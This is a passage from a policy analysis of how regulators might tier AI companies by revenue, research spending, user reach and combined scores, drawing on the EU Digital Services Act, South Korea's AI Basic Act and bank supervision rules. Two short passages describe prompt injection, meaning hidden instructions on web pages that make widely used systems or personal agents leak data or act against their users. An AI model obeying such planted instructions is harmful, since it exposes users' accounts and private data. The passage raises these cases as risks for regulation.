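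Revenue is also a rough indicator of reach, since a company with more customers usually earns more. But it is a poor measure of reach when companies charge different prices. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek champions China’s bid to flood the world with cheap AI* (2026) gives the average cost of a standard task as 2 cents with DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $2.75 with Claude Fable 5. At those prices, DeepSeek would have to complete more than 130 times as many tasks to earn the same amount. DeepSeek also lets people download its models and run them elsewhere, which may bring it no revenue.

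### What spending measures

Spending on AI research avoids some of these problems. It can cover a laboratory that sells nothing, and it includes experiments, failed runs and salaries as well as the final training run. It would also cover a developer like Company E, which keeps every run just below 10^26 operations but still needs an expensive research programme. Unlike total revenue, it excludes a conglomerate's unrelated business.

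A company's research spending is hard to find. Anthropic's expenses for computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) gives a figure of $10 billion for the third quarter alone. These totals include the cost of running Claude for customers, so they don't show how much went on research. This hardly matters for Anthropic, because any plausible research share would exceed the $1 billion trigger. It would matter for a company that spent $1.5 billion on computing, which would be under the trigger if half of that went on research and over it if 70% did.

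Here is how the three companies compare:

| | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Safe Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2026 | $33.2 billion, January to September | $71 million, January to July | No product by late August |
| Spending in 2026 | About $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure, January to September | About $177 million in all, January to July | Not published, but $7 billion raised |
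| Best public model on the Epoch index, August | 162.5 | 154.4 | None |
| Revenue above $500 million? | Yes | Not by July | No sign of it |
| AI research spending above $1 billion a year? | Almost certainly | Probably not | Unknown |

Anthropic spent more than eighty times as much per month on computing alone as DeepSeek appears to have spent on everything. The gap in research spending is probably smaller, since Anthropic has far more paying customers to serve, but DeepSeek's best model was only about seven months behind. Spending seems to predict capability only loosely, at least for a company that can learn from richer rivals' work.

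Companies and regulators could also disagree about what counts as research. Ball and Ramakrishnan would include any activity intended to develop or train a general-purpose model. Casper and colleagues define development more narrowly, leaving out staff, day-to-day operations and hardware purchases. If a developer spends $400 million on researchers, $300 million on buying chips and $500 million on renting computing power for training, its total could be $1.2 billion under Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition, which is above the $1 billion trigger, but only $500 million under the narrower one. Even under Casper and colleagues' definition, it is unclear whether basic research counts, because a technique may end up in a model years later or not at all.

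Appenzeller and Perault give an extreme example of this ambiguity. DeepSeek made one of its small models by training Meta's Llama on about a million worked answers from a DeepSeek model. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, but that the total would be closer to $1 billion if it included all the related research at DeepSeek and Meta. The example counts mainly against thresholds for the cost of a single model, though they use it to argue against cost thresholds in general. A threshold based on each company's total annual spending avoids most of the problem, because nobody has to decide which model a piece of research belonged to.

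Prices distort spending as well as revenue, so two developers could use the same amount of computing power and report quite different spending. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss largely on $5 billion of computing capacity it had secured through short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones.

A regulator could check some of these figures. Casper and colleagues point out that when a developer buys services from another company, the price is clear and auditable even if the amount of computation is not. Estimating internal costs takes more judgement, and most private companies don't publish them. DeepSeek's figures come from unnamed sources, and Anthropic's became public because the company was preparing to sell shares. A spending test would need a law requiring companies to hand over their accounts.

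A spending threshold should also avoid penalising safety work. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on security and evaluation towards its thresholds, so a company just above one could get below it by testing its models less. Few companies would do this to save the cost of an audit, but there is no reason to offer the incentive. Casper and colleagues' exemption for work that only reduces risk would remove this incentive, as long as auditors could check companies' claims about which work qualifies.

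### Why affiliates have to count

A company may be able to avoid either financial test by splitting up. A developer that spends $1.8 billion a year on research could move half of its researchers into a sister company, so that each spends $900 million. A revenue test is even easier to avoid, because one company can train the model and sell nothing while another with the same owner sells access to it. Unless the law adds their revenue together, the company that trained the model stays in the lower tier.

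US law has several ways to deal with this. Courts can sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owner, labour law can treat closely linked businesses as one employer, and banking rules include a test of whether the same people control both firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. Casper and colleagues would also treat separate companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, which would cover two independent firms that divide the work by contract.

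It is harder to decide whether to count an investor's revenue. Tencent is one of DeepSeek's biggest outside backers, and adding its revenue would put DeepSeek above almost any threshold. But Tencent had to invest through a partnership that DeepSeek's founder manages, and it has no voting rights. A test based on control would exclude Tencent's revenue, which seems right because Tencent can't direct how DeepSeek trains or protects its models. A spending test would count Tencent's money once DeepSeek uses it for research.

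### Sparing small firms

Financial size is most useful for deciding which companies can afford to comply with regulation. Arnold and Bernardo suggest exempting some small businesses and giving others lighter duties, such as requiring reports but not the same evaluations. Revenue is a suitable measure for this, but regulators should also consider money from investors. Safe Superintelligence, which is funded by investors, could afford an audit more easily than many companies with sales.

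Revenue and spending are a poor guide to how dangerous a developer's models are. A company that spends $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI probably deserves a closer look, whatever its sales or the size of its largest training run, but low revenue or spending is not good evidence that a developer's models are safe. An exemption for companies with low revenue or spending should therefore remove expensive duties, such as a yearly audit, but keep cheap ones, such as reporting serious incidents. The government should also remain free to test exempt companies' models itself. DeepSeek's financial accounts gave little indication of how capable its models were, but officials could have downloaded the models and tested them.

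## What does reach add, and can it tier companies that only deploy AI?

Reach is how many people, businesses and systems use or depend on an organisation's AI. It gives a better idea of who would be affected if that AI failed than compute, test scores or spending, which barely indicate this. It can also be used to rank companies that have never trained a model.

Reach matters even when a model has no dangerous abilities, such as expertise in biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a system that handles billions of dollars of commerce a day and is used by hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies. An attacker could hide instructions in web pages that the system reads (prompt injection) and do serious damage by making it leak private data or malfunction in many places at once.

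### Ways to measure reach

| Measure | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct users | People who use the company's own app or website | Misses people who use the model inside another company's product |
| Business customers | Organisations that have bought or registered for access | Counts a national bank and a two-person shop as one each |
| Applications built on the model | How many other products depend on it | Somebody has to keep a register |
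| Downloads of open weights | Demand for a model that anyone can run | One download may serve nobody or a million people |
| Difficulty of replacement | What would stop working if the service disappeared | Hard to turn into one number |

These measures can give opposite rankings. Suppose Company F runs a chatbot with 50 million users, and Company G sells a model to 200 insurers, which use it to process the claims of 80 million policyholders. G's direct users are the insurers' few thousand claims staff, so F ranks far above G by number of direct users. But if both products go down, F's users can switch to a rival chatbot within a minute, while claims may go unpaid until the insurers have tested and installed a replacement for G's model.

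Even a quick replacement may not help if it has the same faults. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes the failure of one model that hundreds of applications rely on from the failure of several models at once, which can happen when developers train them on similar data. An insurer that switches from G to a competitor with the same bias gains nothing. Counting G's customers or the competitor's would not reveal this risk.

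### The case for demonstrated impact

In his 2023 essay for Stanford CRFM, Rishi Bommasani argued that governments should ideally tier models by their demonstrated impact on society. Models warrant close examination because they affect people, so a tier should depend on evidence of that effect. Compute reflects what a developer spent on a model, not how widely the model is distributed. Ranking by compute could easily place an enormous model that nobody uses above a cheap one built into a thousand products.

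He also thought nobody could yet measure impact properly. The public mostly uses foundation models through other companies' products, so counting a developer's own users isn't enough. He suggested counting the applications that depend on each model, or adding up those applications' users. The second method treats all users alike, even though the language app Duolingo and the bank Morgan Stanley both used GPT-4 and their customers rely on it for very different things. In 2023, no system existed for tracking downstream use.

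His remedy was a small addition to the EU's planned public register of high-risk AI systems. Anyone registering a system would have to name the foundation models it depends on. Regulators could then count how many high-risk systems use a given model and how many fields those systems cover, much as scientists count citations. This would work for open models too, because the information would come from the companies using a model rather than its developer.

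Since then, counts of direct users have improved greatly. OpenAI has to publish one for part of ChatGPT every six months, and South Korea has written a count of daily users into its AI law. The EU's AI Act also lists business users among the criteria for its upper tier of models. But downstream use is still hard to see. Because the EU has delayed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, even a register that linked systems to models would contain little for now.

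Governments could also record harm directly. Bommasani and colleagues recommended in their California report that governments collect reports of adverse events, meaning harms that occur once a model is in use. With good reports, a regulator would not need to guess a product's harm from its number of users. But reports arrive only after someone has been hurt, so they would not cover a rare kind of disaster until the first one happened.

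### How the EU counts users

Bommasani modeled tiering by impact on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services. The DSA's strictest tier covers "very large" online platforms and search engines, which average at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU. That figure represents 10% of the EU's population, according to the final text published by the Council of the EU. If the population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level, the Commission must reset the threshold to 10% of the new total.

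The law calls a user an "active recipient", meaning anyone who engages with the service at least once in the month. Seeing content is enough, so people count even if they never register or click on anything. Someone who uses both the app and the website should be counted once where possible. Companies may leave out bots if they can do so without extra tracking, and they don't have to track individuals online to make the count accurate.

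The company then averages the monthly figures over six months. A service with 30, 35, 40, 50, 55 and 60 million users over those months averages exactly 45 million, which meets the threshold. The average does not measure how heavily people use a service, so a person who asks a chatbot one question a month counts the same as one who consults it fifty times a day.

Companies must publish their averages at least every six months, and officials can ask for updates more often if a service is growing fast. The Commission designates services using the company's figures or any other information it has, so a company can't avoid the tier by failing to publish. The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company.

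A service can enter the tier on one six-month average, but the Commission ends the designation only after the average has stayed below 45 million for a full year. This stops a service near the threshold from repeatedly entering and leaving. The pornography site Stripchat left this way, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against pornographic platforms*.

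Companies count their own users, which is an obvious weakness. heise online's *Digital Services Act* describes how four large pornography sites, all in the strictest tier, reported far fewer users than six months earlier. Only one was still above the threshold on the new figures. The falls may have been real, but the sites had a good reason to prefer low numbers.

The DSA counts each service's users separately, so a company with three chatbots of 20 million users each would not reach the threshold. It also measures the reach of a service, not of the model behind it, so people who use an OpenAI model inside another company's app don't add to ChatGPT's total.

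### ChatGPT's place in the DSA

ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot in the Digital Services Act's strictest tier. The European Commission announced its designation as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, so they did not yet apply in early December.

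The relevant count covers only ChatGPT's search feature:

| Six months ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

Search Engine Land reported the first two figures, and the latest is from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page. The service was far above the threshold by the end of September 2025, but the Commission took another eleven months to designate it. In April 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether the strictest rules could apply, according to *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026). OpenAI has four months after designation to comply, so the duties will start about fifteen months after that count ended.

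ChatGPT's user numbers were never in doubt, but it was hard to determine what kind of service it is. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's conclusion that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it can search the web when it answers. The Commission had dealt with a similar problem in January. Its *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) explains that WhatsApp qualified through Channels, a feature for broadcasting to large audiences, and not through its private messages.

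It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that only some ChatGPT users use search and that an ordinary chat may not involve a search at all. The designation does not separate the two functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess anyway, and that the assessment could extend to the model's design, including its training data.

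OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks such as illegal content, harm to minors and effects on elections. It must also pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* notes that designation is not a finding of wrongdoing. The same tier includes Roblox, a games platform. It reported 46.6 million users, which is barely over the threshold and about a quarter of the latest figure for ChatGPT search.

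The DSA tiers by reach only within the kinds of service it covers. Company D, the invented firm with a chatbot built on another developer's model, has 60 million users in the EU. It would enter the tier if its chatbot could search the web and at least 45 million of them used that feature. If the chatbot were a companion that only talked to people, D would probably stay outside the tier, even if the companion did more harm than a search tool.

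### South Korea's test

South Korea does use revenue and daily users to decide which foreign AI companies must appoint a local representative. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, gives these criteria for companies without an address or office in the country:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year
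- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least 1 million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year

A company needs to meet only one of them, and it can also qualify if it has been fined for disobeying an order from the science ministry. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) named OpenAI and Google as companies that met the criteria when the law took effect.

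The AI revenue threshold is so low that the other two will seldom matter. About 27,500 people paying $20 a month would bring in $6.6 million a year. DeepSeek earned more than ten times that in the first seven months of 2026, although it was far below the $500 million threshold in the US state laws. The user test mainly adds companies that give their AI away or earn very little from each user.

In *[AI & LAW] 국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, the lawyer 이 (2026) warns that a change in the exchange rate alone could also push a foreign company's revenue over the trillion-won threshold, because officials convert it at the year's average rate. The fine for failing to appoint a representative is a flat 20 million won (about $13,000), which is trivial for the companies concerned, and the government is generally deferring fines for at least the first year.

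Perhaps as a result, compliance has been slow. By early August 2026, only Anthropic had both appointed a representative and filed the paperwork, according to *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* (이, 2026). Google was revising its application and OpenAI had not finished. People in the industry explained the delay differently, saying the big companies were already talking to the ministry and saw no urgency.

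*One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the US technology think tank ITIF, proposes removing the revenue and user thresholds and applying stricter oversight only to systems that the government designates as high-impact, whether the provider is Korean or foreign. High-impact designation would be a better basis than the thresholds for requiring safeguards, but a worse one for requiring a representative, because the government needs someone to contact before it knows whether a system is high-impact, and one of the representative's jobs is to ask the ministry to decide that.

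South Korea decides who must manage the most serious risks by looking at the system rather than its reach, using criteria that include training compute above 10^26 FLOP. The representative rule only ensures that officials can contact a company. A separate consumer-protection rule has the same purpose. Lee (2026) reports in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* that large overseas platforms must appoint a representative for consumer disputes by 21 January 2027. That rule's threshold is 1 trillion won in sales or 1 million monthly users, which is much easier to meet than 1 million daily users.

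### Where reach fails

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot count the people who use it. Toh and Jain describe how others can modify a downloaded model, build it into an agent and upload the result for someone else to modify again, with no information returning to the original developer. Download counts are a poor substitute because a company's servers might fetch the same file a thousand times, while a single download could end up in an app with a million users. A ranking based on known users would therefore place open developers too low, even though they can't withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

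A model that a company uses only internally has almost no reach. If all of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees used an unreleased model, its reach would be less than one eight-thousandth of the DSA threshold. Yet it could be the most capable model in the world and already be helping to build its successor. Counting users more accurately would not help identify such a model. Public capability rankings can miss it too, but a regulator could at least ask to test it.

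Harm per user also varies enormously. A recipe app might have 50 million users, each with a one-in-a-million chance a year of suffering $1,000 of harm. Its expected harm is $50,000 a year. A system that helps three companies run electricity grids might have a 1% chance a year at each of causing a blackout that costs $1 billion. Its expected harm is $30 million a year, or 600 times as much. These figures are invented, but the true range is probably wider.

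Hacker and colleagues warn that the EU's AI Act makes a similar mistake, because its compute threshold can miss small systems embedded in critical infrastructure. They think the DSA identifies systemic risk better, but a user threshold like the DSA's would also miss a small system embedded in a power grid. Hacker and colleagues' own criteria include the number of people affected, whether the harm can be reversed, and whether a failure could spread to other systems.

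Reach is therefore most useful for assessing harms that grow with the audience, such as manipulation, bad medical advice or a single fault that affects all users at once. It is a weak indicator of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because that harm requires only one user.

### The warning from Texas

Deployers far outnumber frontier developers, so a badly drawn rule for them can cover most of the economy. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a Texas bill, HB 1709, which legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025. Bills built on the same framework have appeared in a dozen or more other states.

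The bill dealt with discrimination and covered any AI system whose decisions materially affected whether consumers could get jobs, loans, insurance, healthcare and similar services, or on what terms. Developers, distributors and business users would all have had to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment for such systems. These requirements seem reasonable for software that rejects loan applications, but the bill defined "decision" broadly enough to include small choices that lead up to the final one.

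When an employer advertises a job on social media, the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, which affects who can apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan read the law to mean that the employer would plausibly need an impact assessment for posting the advertisement, and might need one for asking a chatbot to help draft the job description. They thought this burden might deter some companies from adopting AI, and that the law would probably have concentrated decisions about how to adopt AI in senior management.

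Their example is a small business, although they note that the bill exempted companies that the federal government classes as small. The argument also works for a firm with 2,000 employees. A court might have rejected such an extreme reading, but few companies would want to rely on that. The bill wrongly treated being somewhere in the chain that leads to an important decision as equivalent to making it.

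### How financial authorities choose critical suppliers

Financial authorities have faced a similar problem with technology suppliers. Thousands of companies sell software and computing to banks, but only a few could disrupt the financial system by failing. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act and the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 let authorities designate those few as critical and supervise them directly.

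| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets | The Treasury |
| Main concern | A large failure would affect the stability, continuity or quality of financial services | A failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it |
| Customers | Number of financial firms served, their total assets and their importance to the system | Number and type of firms served |
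| What they use it for | Reliance on the supplier for critical or important functions | How material the service is to essential activities |
| Replacement | Lack of real alternatives and difficulty of moving to one | Not named in the statutory test, though regulators consider it when advising the Treasury |

The EU and UK criteria are similar, but the EU's are more explicit about how easily a supplier can be replaced, and the UK's leave more to judgement. Neither regime depends on how the supplier built its technology, so a company offering an AI model could qualify without passing any compute threshold if enough important banks relied on it for payments or trading and could not easily switch. The EU's first list, from November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no company whose main business was AI models.

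Size alone would not get a supplier onto either list. A firm that provided every bank in Europe with an AI tool for planning the staff canteen would have wide reach but would not be critical. HB 1709 had no comparable limit.

### A ranked list for deployers

These sources suggest four indicators for companies that deploy AI without training a frontier model. Their order is a judgement that no source has tested.

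1. **What the system may do without approval.** Toh and Jain offer a scale from 0 to 4. A system at level 0 only answers prompts. At level 1 it uses tools with a person's confirmation, and at level 2 it carries out plans with human checkpoints. At level 3 it works for long periods with authority to act on the outside world. At level 4 it can acquire resources, create further agents or change how it runs.
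2. **How critical the sector is.** Toh and Jain list biological design, critical infrastructure, defence, aviation, financial markets and mass communication. Healthcare and hiring would also rank high in a scheme concerned with individual rights.
3. **How many people it affects.** This should include people who never use the system. A recruitment agency's software may have ten users and reject 200,000 applicants.
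4. **How hard it is to replace.** A regulator would ask how long customers could manage without the system and whether the alternatives depend on the same model.

Autonomy comes first because it determines whether anyone can catch a mistake before it does harm. Starting with autonomy also avoids the trivial cases from Texas. A rule that started with the sector would treat both a chatbot that drafts a job description and software that rejects applicants with nobody checking as hiring. By autonomy, the chatbot is at level 0, since a person reads the draft and decides what to do with it, while the software is at level 3 and should be flagged.

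Applied strictly, this order would rank a tool that only advises doctors below an agent that books restaurants, even though the tool could kill people if doctors trust it too much. Toh and Jain avoid this by letting the highest result on any measure decide the tier. A regulator could do something similar by flagging any system in a very critical sector, whatever its autonomy. It should also check that staff really review what they approve. If they approve 10,000 recommendations a day and change none, the system is in practice acting on its own.

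The number of people affected comes third because it multiplies the harm, while the severity of that harm depends largely on the first two factors. Ease of replacement comes last because it matters mainly for outages. An agent that empties customers' bank accounts is just as dangerous when they can easily switch to another agent.

### Muse and Dots

Personal agents are a good test of the list because they are highly autonomous and have a mass market. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, after launching them in September on more expensive plans. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's competing agent, Muse, within a month and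 a half, according to CNA.

Dots are at level 3 on the autonomy scale, and Muse probably is too if its users let it act through their accounts in the same way. Level 3 is enough for a flag. It is less clear which sector the agents belong to. Arranging a holiday is not critical, but an email account may contain medical letters and may let an agent reset a bank password. A regulator should therefore classify the agents by the most sensitive account they can use, which would put both fairly high.

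Meta's figure of 10 million counts accounts, not active users, so it can't be compared directly with the DSA's figures. It also leaves out everyone who receives an agent's emails or sells it something. If hidden instructions on a popular website took over one in 10,000 of those agents, a thousand people's accounts would be exposed. Replacement matters least here, since most people could go back to writing their own emails, although someone who had connected a dozen accounts would find switching tedious.

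The existing user threshold would not necessarily apply to either product. Muse's users in the US and Canada do not count toward an EU total, and an agent that buys things is not obviously a search engine. OpenAI may still have a duty to assess its agent, because the DSA requires a designated service to assess its risks before adding a function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Once ChatGPT's duties begin in January 2027, an agent offered within it could fall under that requirement if the Commission treats the agent as part of the service.

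Meta and OpenAI also train large models, so rules for developers give regulators another way to examine them. A start-up that sold the same kind of agent using a rented model would be in none of the developer tiers. It would still get the same flag for autonomy here, and the regulator would first ask how much the agent can spend without approval and whether the user can undo its actions.

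## How should several indicators be combined into one ranking?

Compute, capability, spending and reach put AI organisations in different orders, so a regulator that uses more than one of them needs a rule for combining them. Take three invented companies, each scored out of 100 on three indicators:

| Company | Compute | Capability | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 60 | 20 |
| Y | 50 | 85 | 40 |
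| Z | 20 | 50 | 95 |

X trains very large models that few people use. Y has the most capable models, and Z has built a modest one into products that are almost everywhere. The main rules give these results:

| Rule | Result | Error it favours | AI scheme that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three scores must reach 50 | Nobody flagged | Too few flagged | Upper tier of the US state laws |
| Any one score of 50 is enough | All three flagged | Too many flagged | South Korea's test for foreign companies |
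| Average with equal weights | Y (58.3), X (56.7), Z (55.0) | Too few, if a company is extreme in only one way | Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly |
| Average weighted 50%, 30%, 20% | X (67.0), Y (58.5), Z (44.0) | As above | – |
| Average weighted 20%, 30%, 50% | Z (66.5), Y (55.5), X (46.0) | As above | – |
| Highest score decides | Z (95), X (90), Y (85) | Too many flagged | Toh and Jain's access tiers |
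| Compute of at least 50, then a capability test | Y (85), X (60), Z never tested | Too few flagged | Heim and Koessler's first filter |

### Flagging too few or too many

The state laws put a developer in the upper tier only if it passes both a compute and a revenue threshold, and the FRONTIER Act adds a spending condition. Each extra condition can only shorten the list of developers in that tier. South Korea's rule for foreign companies accepts any one of several tests, so adding a test can only lengthen its list.

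Flagging only companies that meet every indicator can give very different results from flagging those that meet at least one. Suppose each of three indicators flags 80% of dangerous companies and 10% of harmless ones, and that their errors are unrelated. Requiring all three would flag 51% of the dangerous companies and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Requiring only one would flag 99% of the dangerous companies and 27% of the harmless ones. The gap would be smaller in practice because real indicators are often wrong about the same companies. For example, compute and spending both miss a frugal developer.

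Brundage and colleagues note that people differ in how willing they are to accept needless audits or missed dangers. The cost of a duty should help determine how much evidence to require before imposing it. Appointing a local representative is cheap, so South Korea can reasonably risk including too many companies, but a yearly audit is expensive, which is a reason to require more evidence first. Laws can also mix the rules, as Anthropic's proposal does by requiring a very large model and either high AI revenue or high research spending.

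Starting with an easily measured indicator saves a small office a lot of work, but makes mistakes hard to discover. Z falls below the compute cutoff, so nobody measures its capability or finds out whether excluding it was a mistake. A regulator could test a few randomly chosen companies below the cutoff each year to estimate how many dangerous ones it is missing. It could also keep the power to add companies below the cutoff, as the European Commission can for models below its compute threshold.

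None of the laws and bills described earlier uses a weighted score. The closest AI example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, although its weights come from a statistical model. An average lets low scores offset a high one, so a company that is moderate on everything can rank above one that is extreme on a single indicator. A developer whose model scored 100 for dangerous capability, 10 for compute and 10 for reach would average 40 and rank below X, Y and Z. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* tells designers to consider whether one indicator should be able to offset another. Low scores elsewhere clearly should not offset a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, because a single user with that help is enough to cause the harm.

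### Weights are a judgement about harm

Each of the three weighted averages ranks a different company first, although nothing about the companies changed. A regulator worried about what a developer might build next has a reason to favour compute, and one worried about mass manipulation or outages has a reason to favour reach. Even with better measurements of X, Y and Z, they would still have to decide which harm matters more. Equal weights also require this judgement, since they treat a point of reach as equal in importance to a point of compute.

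It helps to check how much the order depends on the weights. If every possible set of weights is equally likely, X and Z each come first 36% of the time, and Y, which leads under equal weights, comes first only 28% of the time. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) recommends tests of this kind, which also vary the indicators included and the treatment of missing data. It also warns that weights can become the subject of political dispute. Such disputes seem certain in AI, because a company that ranks lower faces less scrutiny. For example, X would drop to last place if reach counted most, and Z would if compute did.

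In a 2023 essay for Stanford CRFM, Bommasani nevertheless saw potential in mixed approaches, because the indicators that are easiest to measure are often not the most relevant. Combining indicators could balance ease of measurement with relevance.

### Letting the highest score decide

Toh and Jain avoid explicit weights in their Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM). They assess a system's capability (C), autonomy (A), field of use (D, for "domain consequence") and usage and safety (S). Each assessment gives a tier from 1 to 3, and the system's tier is

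T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Suppose a school buys a homework tutor built on a small model. Its capability and educational purpose both indicate tier 1, but it also works for days at a time with authority to email parents and spend the school's money, which puts it in tier 3. The supplier can't lower its tier by declaring that it is for education. Toh and Jain want training compute to work the same way, so that a large training run can raise a system's tier but a small one can't lower it.

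However, one mistaken assessment can put a system in too high a tier. If each of the four assessments were too high 10% of the time, independently of the others, about a third of true tier 1 systems would end up in a higher tier. The rule also ignores everything below the maximum, so it treats a system that reaches tier 3 in one respect like one that reaches it in all four. A regulator that needed a finer ranking could compare the second-highest results.

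The rule still requires a judgement about harm. Z's 95 for reach outranks X's 90 for compute only if the two scales are comparable, which in MAIAM depends on where someone sets the tier boundaries on each scale. Toh and Jain would have independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, set those boundaries. Developers could assign their own tiers quickly, but nobody would have verified them, and thresholds in statutes tend to be crude and slow to change.

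MAIAM assigns tiers to systems, so using it to rank organisations requires an extra step. The simplest would be to give each organisation the tier of its highest-ranked system, counting systems that only its staff can use.

### How supervisors score the largest banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of central banks and bank supervisors, has used a weighted score for more than a decade to identify banks whose failure could damage the world economy. The score, described in the committee's *Global systemically important banks*, measures how much damage a bank's failure would do. The committee deliberately left out how likely the bank is to fail.

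Size decides which banks must supply the full data. They are the 75 largest, any others that were on the previous year's list, and any that national supervisors add. The Committee then scores them in five categories, each worth 20%:

| Category | Indicators and their share of the total score |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, meaning roughly everything the bank owns or has committed (20%) |
| Cross-border activity | Claims abroad (10%), liabilities abroad (10%) |
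| Interconnectedness | Assets and liabilities within the financial system (6.67% each), securities issued (6.67%) |
| Substitutability | Payments (6.67%), assets held for customers (6.67%), underwriting (3.33%), trading volume (3.33%) |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, hard-to-value assets, securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) |

For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for all banks in the sample and multiplies by 10,000, so a bank with 3% of the total gets a score of 300. The Committee averages the indicator scores within each category and then averages the five category scores.

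The 2019 version of the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* calculates a score for an imaginary bank. The bank has €2 trillion of the sample's €80 trillion in exposures, so it scores 250 for size. It scores 208 for interconnectedness, 392 for complexity and 63 for cross-border activity. It also holds a fifth of all customer assets, which raises its substitutability average to 837, but the Committee caps that category at 500. The final score is the average of the five category scores, which is 283 with the cap and would have been 350 without it.

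A score of 130 or more puts a bank on the list, and the score also determines its tier, or "bucket". Each bucket is 100 points wide and sets how much extra capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) the bank needs, as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* gives the boundaries, and Portfolio.hu's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026) lists the banks in each bucket in November 2026:

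| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5, including HSBC and Citigroup |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7, including Barclays and UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16, including Deutsche Bank and ING |

The imaginary bank is in bucket 2, but would have been in bucket 3 without the cap. Regulators try to keep the top bucket empty, so that the prospect of a 3.5% charge discourages banks from growing into it. If a bank's score reached it, the Committee would add another bucket above. The ranking moves slowly, and only BNP Paribas and Japan's MUFG changed bucket this year (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*).

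Supervisors can override the formula, but the Committee expects this to be rare. They must justify an override by the impact of a bank's failure, not its likelihood, and document their reasons with evidence that others can verify. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower the bank's requirement than to raise it, while the reverse holds for foreign supervisors. This makes it harder for a country to be lenient with its own banks or to burden those of its rivals.

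### Equal weights can have unequal effects

The Committee introduced the cap because substitutability was affecting some banks' scores more than intended. *Transparent Systemic-Risk Scoring* (Benoit, Hurlin and Pérignon, 2016) attributes this to differences in how widely banks' scores vary within each category. All five categories have the same average, but scores vary far more in some than in others, and the categories with the widest spread dominate the ranking. In effect, each category is weighted by the standard deviation of its scores.

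They also object to the cap. If a category is capped at 5%, a bank with 17% of it would get the same score if it shrank to 6% or grew to 20%. Banks that score high in an uncapped category also have a reason to lobby for a cap on it. Using data on 106 banks, they found that the existing cap moved two banks to different buckets and changed total required capital by more than €17 billion. Other plausible caps would have changed it by up to €137 billion. Instead of using a cap, they would divide the scores in each category by their standard deviation before averaging. *Pitfalls in systemic-risk scoring* (Benoit, Hurlin and Perignon, 2019) again found severe distortions, using data on 119 banks.

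The same thing would happen with AI companies. Epoch AI estimated the chips available to Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, and scored their best models in August 2026. Each company's share of the group's chips ranges from about 6% to 47%, but its share of the group's capability points ranges only from 19.6% to 20.6%. An equally weighted average of the two shares therefore ranks the companies in the same order as chips alone. Dividing each indicator by its standard deviation before averaging moves OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of Meta, though Google stays first.

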